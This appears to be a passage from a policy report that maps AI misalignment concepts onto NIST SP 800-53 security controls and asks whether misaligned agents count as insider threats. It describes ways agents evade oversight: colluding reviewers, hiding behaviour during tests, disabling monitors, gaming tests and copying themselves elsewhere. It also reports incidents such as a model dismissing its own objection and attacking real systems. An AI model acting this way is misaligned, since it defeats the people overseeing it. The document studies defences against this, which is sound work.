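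Power-seeking includes gaining resources or influence, which an agent can do by permitted means. It might persuade an administrator to grant it wider access by giving a plausible reason. AC-6 wouldn't block that access, because it is authorised. The review under AC-6(7) could still catch the problem if the reviewer independently checks whether the agent needs the access, rather than relying on its explanation. An agent might also open an account with an outside cloud company, where its operator doesn't manage the permissions.

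AC-6 also covers cases unrelated to power-seeking, so it is only a partial match ("intersects with"). It is still the most useful of the six matches because security teams already know how to measure the access an agent gains.

### Scheming and insider-threat controls

PM-12, which NIST wrote with employees in mind, calls for an insider threat programme with an incident team drawn from several disciplines. Its discussion stresses human resources records because "ongoing patterns of disgruntled behavior" and conflicts with colleagues often precede some insider crimes. An AI agent has no such records, and a scheming agent would probably seem cooperative. PM-12's centralized analysis of information from different sources is more useful for AI, since it could connect a small change to a log with an odd network request an hour later.

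Some of the monitoring enhancements have the same limitation. Under SI-4(21), an organisation monitors people more closely during a probationary period. A company could do this with a newly installed agent, but an agent that was hiding its goal would have a strong reason to behave well until the period ended.

Separation of duties (AC-5) is more promising because it doesn't require anyone to detect a motive. An organisation divides a sensitive job so that nobody can complete it alone, which NIST says reduces the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion". But two AI agents might not need to communicate to collude. If one writes code and the other reviews it, the company has separated the duties on paper. If both run the same model, however, they may have learned the same goal, and the reviewer could let the writer's sabotage through. A human reviewer or an unrelated model would make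 the separation more meaningful.

Agents that do communicate might be easier to catch. Under SC-31, covert channel analysis, developers look for hidden routes that could carry information between parts of a system, and estimate how much each could carry. An analysis that treated each agent's environment as a separate domain might have found the shared service that agents used as a message board in the Hugging Face incident. Other routes might still have remained open, since NIST acknowledges that eliminating covert channels completely is usually impossible without a significant loss of performance.

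All of these controls partly address scheming. They can limit or reveal a covert action, but none would uncover a hidden goal that the agent hadn't yet acted on.

### Evaluation awareness and developer testing

SA-11 requires a developer to test that security and privacy controls work as intended, following a plan, and to keep evidence of the results and correct any flaws found. To strengthen this evidence, enhancement SA-11(3) requires an independent party to verify that the developer carried out its test plans correctly, and enhancement SA-11(7) requires the developer to verify that the tests cover all the required controls.

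Even if all of this is in order, the result could still be misleading. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 trials to see whether an agent will switch off its own logging, and it never does. If the trials are independent, zero failures in 1,000 would normally justify 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3% (3 ÷ 1,000). That calculation assumes the agent behaves the same way in the trials as in real use.

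If the agent recognised the trials as tests because every customer had an invented name, the 0.3% figure applies only to situations that look like tests. An independent verifier could confirm that all 1,000 trials took place and that nobody altered the results, but the evidence would still be unrepresentative. Running another 10,000 trials with the same invented names would lower the figure without showing how the agent behaves when it does not recognise a test.

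The catalogue's SC-30 control covers concealment and misdirection, including the use of randomness to make a system harder for adversaries to predict. A test designer could borrow these techniques to make a test environment harder to recognise. However, the purpose of SC-30 is to mislead attackers about a real system, and an organisation could implement it fully without changing its tests.

Evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested, has no counterpart in the control catalogue. SA-11, which covers developer testing and evaluation, neither prevents this recognition nor reveals when it has happened, so "no relationship" is the right label for the mapping.

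### Loss of control and monitoring

Several enhancements of SI-4 would help a company notice an agent copying itself to an outside server. SI-4(4) covers unusual outgoing traffic, SI-4(11) lists large file transfers and long-lasting connections as examples of anomalies, and SI-4(18) addresses covert removal of information.

An organisation can detect the transfer without regaining control. Under SI-4(7), the system notifies staff and takes the "least-disruptive actions" that will end a suspicious event, and NIST counts a request for a human response as one of these. This approach is reasonable for an office network, where an unnecessary shutdown could do more harm than the intrusion, but it is riskier with an agent that can finish copying itself before anyone reads the message.

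Under SI-6, an organisation periodically verifies that its security functions are working and can choose to have the system shut down if they aren't. This would be useful against an agent that disables its own monitoring, but the organisation decides how often to check. If it checks every 24 hours, an agent that switches off the monitor just after a check could run unmonitored for almost a full day.

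SC-24 comes closest to safety engineering. It requires systems to fail into a known state, and NIST notes that a safe state can prevent injury to people and destruction of property. But the organisation has to list the types of failure in advance, and an agent that ignores its operators may not have failed in this sense, because its hardware and software could be working properly.

These controls are again partial counterparts, so the relation is "intersects with". They cover only the organisation's own systems, as does the Cybersecurity Framework item on containment that US agencies cite for terminating an agent.

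### Specification gaming: when every action is authorised

Specification gaming is harder to match because an agent can do it without breaking a rule. One example is the coding agent that leaves the tests alone but writes code that recognises their inputs and returns the expected answers:

| Step | Relevant control | Why the control doesn't stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the tests | AC-6, least privilege | It needs to know what the program should do |
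| It edits the program | SI-7, software integrity | SI-7 detects unauthorised changes, and this change is authorised |
| It runs the tests, which pass | SA-11, developer testing | The developer has genuine evidence of a pass |
| It submits the program | SI-4, system monitoring | The activity looks like normal work |

The developer wanted a working program but specified something slightly different, and the controls enforce that specification. The agent is identified and its actions are completely recorded, but it has not violated the policy.

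Manual code review, SA-11(4), is the best candidate. NIST reserves it for critical code and says it can find weaknesses that "require knowledge of the application's requirements or context". A reviewer who knows what the program is for would probably see that a list of ready-made answers can't be right, even though the tests failed to capture that purpose.

Another enhancement, SA-11(8), includes code coverage analysis, which measures how much of a program the tests run. This would help detect the agent that deletes failing tests, because if coverage fell from 80% to 60% overnight, someone would have a reason to look. But the agent could raise coverage again by replacing the deleted tests with new ones that run every line of the program without checking any of the results.

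Adding more metrics has limited value if the agent knows what they are. An empty test is less likely to satisfy a human reviewer, but reviewers have limited time and agents can produce a lot of code. SA-11(4) intersects with specification gaming as a partial counterpart. It is most useful in programs where a knowledgeable person can still read the important parts.

### Goal misgeneralisation and what a model has learned

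In its discussion of malicious code, NIST recommends practices that ensure software "does not perform functions other than the functions intended", which is close to what alignment researchers want. A reviewer can compare an ordinary program's code with its design, but a trained model's goal isn't written in its code, so a reviewer can't check it the same way.

Integrity checks also can't detect that a model learned the wrong goal in training. Under SI-7(6), an organisation can use a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, to confirm that a file hasn't changed. A model with the wrong goal will pass this check as long as its weights are the ones the developer approved.

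Fuzz testing, covered by SA-11(8), seems more promising. A tester feeds a program random or malformed data to make it fail. In the video game with the coin, a tester could place the coin at random, and the system would run past it. However, the enhancement is about problems such as memory corruption and user privilege errors, and neither would occur in the game. The tester would notice the failure only if they had specified that the system was supposed to reach the coin.

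NIST's January outline comes closest to providing a check on learned behaviour. In it, NIST warns that small configuration changes can significantly alter how a predictive model behaves, and expands CM-4 (impact analyses) to include model behaviour. This would give a company a reason to retest a model after changing its settings. But CM-4 covers changes to the system, and in the coin example the change was in the environment.

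None of these controls tests which goals a model has learned, so none covers goal misgeneralisation. NIST could partly cover it by adding a requirement to the agent overlay for tests in conditions that differ from training.

### The AI Controls Matrix and its 74.4%

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of 243 controls designed for AI. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* estimates how well SP 800-53 addresses each control, with an average of 74.4%. It rates coverage as full for 37 controls, substantial for 161, partial for 43 and weak for two.

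The figure doesn't show that a company with SP 800-53 in place has dealt with about three-quarters of its AI risk, partly because much of the matrix covers conventional security. It has 21 controls on encryption and keys, 15 on data centres and 14 on devices such as laptops. SP 800-53 handles these well. For automatic lock screens, the only gap Open Security Architecture identifies is that the matrix extends the requirement to AI workstations. The group specifically about models has only 13 controls, and the analysis finds no equivalent in SP 800-53 for the first.

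The average also hides individual failures. If all 243 controls have equal weight, each contributes at most 0.41 percentage points. If five controls that are very important for agents had average scores and were all rescored as zero after closer review, the overall figure would fall by only about 1.5 points, to 72.9%.

More fundamentally, a risk missing from the matrix can't lower the score. None of the 243 titles refers to an AI system's goals or deception. A percentage based on those controls can therefore be as high as 100% even though neither catalogue includes a way to find out what an agent is trying to achieve.

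The matrix does have controls whose titles suggest they would help contain a misaligned agent. In several cases, though, the analysis discusses a different subject from the one in the title:

| Control in the matrix | What the coverage analysis discusses |
|---|---|
| AIS-11, Agents Security Boundaries | Security of machine learning pipelines |
| AIS-13, AI Sandboxing | Red teaming |
| GRC-15, Human supervision | Reporting AI incidents to regulators and others |
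| IAM-19, Agent Access Restriction | Separate roles for data scientists, engineers and other staff |
| TVM-11, Guardrails | Intelligence about threats to AI |

The titles and the explanations may come from different versions of the matrix. The rating for "Human supervision" apparently reflects how well SP 800-53 covers incident reporting, so it is little help to a company judging whether a person can stop its agent. Open Security Architecture describes its weightings as informed estimates and recommends that qualified assessors validate them before anyone uses them for compliance. For these five controls, an assessor would need to redo the weightings from the text of the matrix.

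### The closest control for each concept

The relations and grades below are inferences from the wording of SP 800-53, not NIST's own judgements.

| Concept | Closest control | Relation | Counterpart | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | SA-11(4), manual code review | Intersects with | Partial | Shortcuts that a reviewer misses or has no time to look for |
| Goal misgeneralisation | SA-11(8), dynamic code analysis | No relationship | None | The learned goal, and behaviour in unfamiliar conditions |
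| Scheming | AC-5, separation of duties; PM-12, insider threat programme | Intersects with | Partial | A hidden goal before the agent acts on it, and agents that share one |
| Evaluation awareness | SA-11, developer testing | No relationship | None | Whether behaviour in tests matches behaviour in use |
| Power-seeking | AC-6, least privilege | Intersects with | Partial | Influence, outside resources and access gained by persuasion |
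| Loss of control | SI-4, system monitoring; SI-6, function verification | Intersects with | Partial | Fast-moving agents, and copies on other organisations' systems |

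## Whether a misaligned agent should be treated as an insider threat

Security teams already have a category for harm that comes from someone they trust. An insider is, roughly, a person who does harm with access that the organisation gave them. Several researchers and security companies argue that a misaligned AI agent belongs in the same category. The argument has four steps:

1. A misaligned agent does harm through its actions, such as sending files or changing code.
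2. Security controls limit actions whatever the reason behind them.
3. Organisations already pay for these controls and audit them.
4. They should therefore handle misalignment through their insider-threat programmes.

Least privilege illustrates the second step, since it restrains a power-seeking agent even if no one knows its motive. But there is an objection to each step, and some of these objections have only partial answers.

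### Who makes the argument

Paul Martin, a former head of the British government's protective security agency, and Sarah Mercer of the Alan Turing Institute outlined the idea of AI as an insider risk in RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* in January 2025. A few months later, in *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), they defined an insider as a person who abuses an organisation's trust in ways that could do harm. They argue that the definition also works for AI if "entity" replaces "person". They don't think an AI system has to intend harm to count as an insider, and they doubt that a language model's misleading answers are evidence of scheming.

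Anthropic also used the phrase "insider threats" in 2025, in the subtitle of its research on "agentic misalignment". Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, cite that research as evidence that a model might blackmail its developer or the organisation using it. They caution that a model that does this in an adversarial experiment won't necessarily do it in real use.

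Pistillo and colleagues, most of whom work at Apollo Research, make the fullest version of the argument. They start from a 2012 US government definition of insider threat, which covers the use of authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security. It requires access and harm but no malice. AI models now have the access, because the US military runs them on classified networks. Pistillo and colleagues then match misaligned behaviour to existing types of insider risk, which makes their memo a small crosswalk:

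| Behaviour seen in research | Possible type of insider risk |
|---|---|
| Whistleblowing without telling the operator | Unauthorised disclosure (a leak) |
| Blackmail | Unauthorised disclosure (a leak) |
| Sabotage | Virtual sabotage; intentional or unintentional cyber threat |
| Copying itself or its weights elsewhere | Unauthorised disclosure; cyber threat; theft |
| Secretly gaining privileges | No direct match, but it widens the agent's access |
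| Lying and subverting oversight | No direct match, but it delays detection |

Some of these matches are loose. Blackmail is a threat to disclose something, so it becomes a leak only if the model carries out the threat. One of the definitions they use describes a leak as a disclosure "to the media", which would leave out a model that secretly emailed a regulator. The two rows without a direct match are the closest to power-seeking and scheming, so the insider categories have no entry for the alignment concepts that sound most like insider behaviour.

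The agent that deletes failing tests is also hard to classify. "Virtual sabotage" includes deleting code to prevent regular operations, but the agent deletes code to get a passing build.

### Harmful actions that the organisation authorised

The first objection is that an agent can do harm without exceeding its access. Bhushan (2026) makes this point in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, discussing UK AI Security Institute tests in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real project while the sandbox remained secure. In his view, the agent's capability was broader than its intended authority.

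In that case the tester could have narrowed the capability, for example by blocking the agent from opening accounts on outside websites. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public information, describes a harder case. A defence ministry gives an AI system access to its inventory, procurement and transport systems. The AI system pursues efficiency targets, reroutes supplies based on its own threat assessments, and gives plausible explanations when anyone asks. After six months, forward positions are short of supplies, and nobody finds out until the fighting starts.

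The ministry can't remove the system's power to reroute supplies, because that is the system's job. There is no intrusion to investigate and perhaps no single event that counts as an incident. The ministry is both the operator and the victim.

Supporters of the insider argument can reply that this is why the category exists. An insider programme assumes that the person already has access and looks for signs of misuse. *Signals in the Noise* suggests some signs, such as contracts going to fewer and fewer suppliers. Many institutions have decades of relevant records, so an analyst could look for a change after the AI system was introduced.

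That reply is fair, but it changes who has to detect the harm. A security analyst can tell that an account opened a file it shouldn't have, but judging whether 40 changes of route were bad logistics takes someone who understands logistics. The study calls such detection "a judgement call, not a technical finding". So the first step of the argument is true, but an organisation can have a complete record of an agent's actions and still not recognise the harm in them.

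### Containing an agent and controlling it

The second step is strongest when nobody can work out what an agent was thinking. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, describes incidents that Anthropic found when it reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. In one, Claude Mythos 5 was working on a hacking exercise. According to the prompt, it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude registered an account on a public software library, and a package from the exercise ran on fifteen real systems within about an hour.

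Claude reasoned that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, and that it was "not okay". It then concluded that the environment was staged, and it carried on. A block on outgoing connections would have protected the fifteen systems regardless of what Claude believed.

But the block would not have changed Claude's readiness to explain away its own objection. The second difficulty is that limiting an agent's actions does not change its goal or its bad habit of reasoning. Verma, writing for the same institute in December, distinguishes containing agents from controlling them. AI companies quickly tightened their test environments after the summer's escapes, but in her view both containment and control depend on detection, which has lagged behind.

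Containment limits what an agent can reach. Control, as in "loss of control", means that people can reliably direct, correct and stop it. An organisation can have either without the other. An agent with open internet access that always stops when told to is under control but not contained. A coding agent in a sealed sandbox is contained, but if it writes a program that only recognises the test inputs, its developer will release the faulty program outside the sandbox.

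A counterargument is that containment is often enough and that companies have neglected it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, agree with security practitioners that the summer's events were "primarily a security story". They argue that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and that companies would probably achieve more by spending extra money on restraining agents than on aligning them. The incidents that the Institute for Security and Technology examined partly support this view, because in each one the testers had disabled some safety filters, nobody was monitoring in real time, and there was a route to the internet.

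Employers also manage people without being certain of their goals. A bank doesn't need to know whether a cashier is honest if two people have to open the vault.

Kapoor and Narayanan are probably right about the Hugging Face case, but they don't claim that it settles the matter. They write that securing agents is not a solved problem and that companies will control more capable agents only if they invest enough in securing them. An organisation that relies on containment alone has to keep its controls ahead of every new model, because the agent's goal matters again as soon as the controls fall behind.

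### Motives, pace and deterrence

The third step assumes that a programme built for people will work on software. WorkOS, a company that sells identity software, points out that insider programmes look for a person with a reason, such as debt, resentment or a bribe. SC Media lists four features of human behaviour that made insider risk manageable:

- One person has one identity.
- People work at human speed, so defenders have time to react.
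- People have careers and reputations to lose.
- People behave in patterns, so unusual behaviour stands out.

It argues that agents break all four. The first is easy to repair with separate accounts. The others are harder.

The clearest problem with treating a misaligned agent as an insider threat is that agents can act much faster than organisations respond to insiders. WorkOS cites research by the Ponemon Institute in which organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident, down from 81 the year before. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an average of 15 hours for detection and response, from a survey of 600 chief information security officers by the security company Trellix. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that OpenAI's agents took over four and a half days.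 At that average rate, the agents would have taken about 2,400 actions in 15 hours.

Deterrence hardly carries over to AI agents. As an equivalent, Martin and Mercer suggest convincing outsiders that any attempt to plant or manipulate an AI insider will fail. This might discourage a foreign intelligence service, but it does nothing about an agent whose goal came from its training.

Vetting carries over to AI systems a little better, although Martin and Mercer concede that none of the usual checks on a job applicant applies directly. They propose analogies instead. A model card, the document in which a developer describes a model, is a kind of CV, and a public body could keep a register of misbehaviour that would serve as a criminal record. The analogy is weakest when the developer replaces the model. Most known human insiders turn harmful after they join, and their colleagues usually have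 some chance to notice a change. An upgrade can put a different model behind the same account overnight, so an organisation would have to repeat its checks for each upgrade.

Some investigators doubt the whole comparison with human threats. One interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* called it "more restrictive than helpful". When analysts discover a new Russian-backed hacking group, they can draw on decades of writing about what Russia wants, but they have no such background on a rogue agent. *Signals in the Noise* argues that this objection applies more to an agent that has escaped than to one working inside an institution, where investigators know the agent's task, its access and the people it reports to, much as they would for an employee.

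A company can't put a job applicant through the same temptation a thousand times, but Martin and Mercer note that a company can run any number of automated tests on a language model. These tests are less informative if the model recognises them.

Pistillo and colleagues accept that the existing programmes need changes. Most official definitions refer to "a person" or "personnel", so a government agency could follow its insider policy fully without ever examining its AI systems. They recommend testing models in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously, and deciding in advance which behaviour would make a model lose its access. An organisation that did this would keep its insider programme's budget, authority and incident team, but it would have to replace most of its methods for spotting suspects and let software cut off an agent's access before a person has read the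 alert.

### The risk of marking misalignment as covered

If a company lists misaligned agents under "insider threat" in its risk register, managers may wrongly assume that the insider programme deals with them. This mistake is easy to make because security firms often use the phrase for other risks. Palo Alto Networks' *6 Predictions for the AI Economy* calls an autonomous agent a potent "insider threat", but it mostly describes agents with badly configured access and agents that an attacker has hijacked. In SC Media's *AI agents shape up to be leading insider threat this year*, a Palo Alto Networks executive describes a "superuser problem", in which agents gain wide access without proper oversight. Excessive access and hijacking are real problems, but a company could solve them with the firm's products and still know nothing about what its agents learned in training.

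The Trellix survey has a similar weakness. It found that 95% of companies count AI agents among their insider risks, but a company could do so because it fears prompt injection rather than misalignment.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses a narrower term, "agentic insider threat", for an alignment failure that comes from training, not from an adversary. The concept is very close to goal misgeneralisation. The paper compares such an agent to a loyal employee who has absorbed a slightly wrong version of the organisation's goals, passes every audit, and causes trouble only in a situation the audits didn't include.

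The survey also argues that no evaluation before deployment can detect such an agent. That is true only because it defines the agent as one that behaves correctly under evaluation. Testers who added the missing situation to their evaluation might well catch it. The definition also excludes the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they misbehaved during an evaluation.

The broad and narrow versions of the category compare as follows:

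| Concept | Insider risk, as Pistillo and colleagues apply it | "Agentic insider threat" |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Partial: unwitting harm through authorised access | Partial: if it comes from training and tests miss it |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Partial: only once the agent does harm | Direct: a wrong goal that appears in new conditions |
| Scheming | Partial: covert leaks and sabotage | Partial: an agent that seems loyal, whether or not it is hiding anything |
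| Evaluation awareness | None | Partial: correct behaviour under test conditions |
| Power-seeking | Partial: gaining privileges makes other harm worse | None |
| Loss of control | Partial: an agent that copies itself elsewhere | None |

The practical reply to this objection is that if misalignment is missing from the risk register, it probably has no owner or budget, while even an incomplete entry at least makes someone responsible for asking questions. This is persuasive as long as the entry records what the programme can't do. For example, an entry that lists access restrictions, monitoring and revocation under insider threat would also need to state that the agent's learned goal has not been assessed.

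### Trend Micro's three kinds of rogue AI

The company could also record why an agent went wrong. In 2024, Trend Micro divided rogue AI into three kinds, with a different defence for each:

| Kind | Example | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious: an attacker's own AI system | A small language model, disguised as a system update, reads the victim's emails for valuable information | Data and network protection |
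| Subverted: an attacker misuses someone else's system | A jailbreak in the standing instructions removes a chatbot's safeguards for every user | Authorisation and content guardrails |
| Accidental: no attacker | A staff chatbot answers a question about careers with colleagues' salaries | Close monitoring of resources |

Only subverted and accidental agents are insiders in the ordinary sense. The division is useful because an insider-threat team that mistakes the salary leak for subversion will waste time looking for an attacker.

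However, it handles scheming badly. A scheming agent has no attacker behind it, so it has to be classed as "accidental", alongside design flaws and bugs. The defence suggested for that category suits an agent that uses up a company's computing budget by creating endless subtasks, but an agent that hides its aim might use no more resources than usual.

Trend Micro complained in *Rogue AI*, a later post in the same series, that nobody was linking the cause of a failure to its attack context, meaning who is attacking whom and with what resources. OWASP's list for language models offered good mitigations but didn't address whether harm was intentional. ATLAS covered subverted systems but not malicious ones. MIT's repository recorded causes, including intent, but wasn't a guide to attacks.

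Several later frameworks have answered part of the complaint:

- **ATLAS** added "Deploy AI Agent" in January 2026, which covers malicious agents. It still has no place for accidental ones.
- **OWASP** gave rogue agents their own entry in December 2025. The entry includes both misaligned and compromised agents, so the code ASI10 doesn't show which kind an incident involved.
- **The US agencies' guidance** of October 2026 separates accidental cases from the other two by asking whether anyone instructed the action. It also distinguishes the source of an incident from its target, which supplies some of the context. It doesn't divide uninstructed actions by cause.
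- **The 2026 survey of threats to agents** describes each threat by the adversary's position, knowledge and goal and by how long the threat persists. For alignment failure, it gives the position as "none" and the origin as training.

The survey's scheme comes closest to what Trend Micro wanted, because one entry holds both the cause and the context. But it comes from a research paper, and the US guidance is more likely to affect what companies write in their incident reports.

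### Whether alignment terms are too vague to audit

There is a good case for security language despite these objections. An auditor can check in an afternoon whether an agent's account has administrator rights, but nobody has a comparable procedure for certifying that the agent isn't scheming.

Even specialists use the alignment terms inconsistently. Apollo Research reviewed 130 works on loss of control and found that some definitions included failures that already occur, while others implicitly required a highly advanced or superintelligent system. The Institute for Security and Technology labelled the Hugging Face attack "goal misgeneralization" because the model was "hyperfocused" on its assigned challenge. On the usual definition, however, an agent that tries to fool its scorer is gaming its specification. Although the institute wrote before METR published its findings about the scorer,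 two auditors with the same evidence could easily disagree in the same way.

Institutions with the power to act also respond to security language. After the attack, a congressional subcommittee on cybersecurity asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. In October, NSA, CISA and NIST published practices for agents that act without instruction, but in 2024 NIST had deleted the wording on misaligned goals from its generative AI profile. The comparison is imperfect because by 2026 agents had broken into a real company, and officials might have responded regardless of the terms used.

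Vagueness is also fixable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) describes turning loss of control from a "diffuse, abstract risk" into severity levels that policymakers can use to decide when to step in. Moving from level 3 to level 4, for example, depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. The institute placed the summer's incidents at level 2 because the agents had reached real systems and several signs pointed to the same problem. An auditor who disputed that rating would know what evidence to bring.

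On balance, organisations should treat a misaligned agent as an insider threat when they decide what it may access, how closely to watch it and how to cut it off. But they shouldn't leave the whole problem to the insider threat team. That team can revoke an agent's account within minutes, but it can't retrain the model. If the company then issues a new account, the same model will regain access with the same goal.
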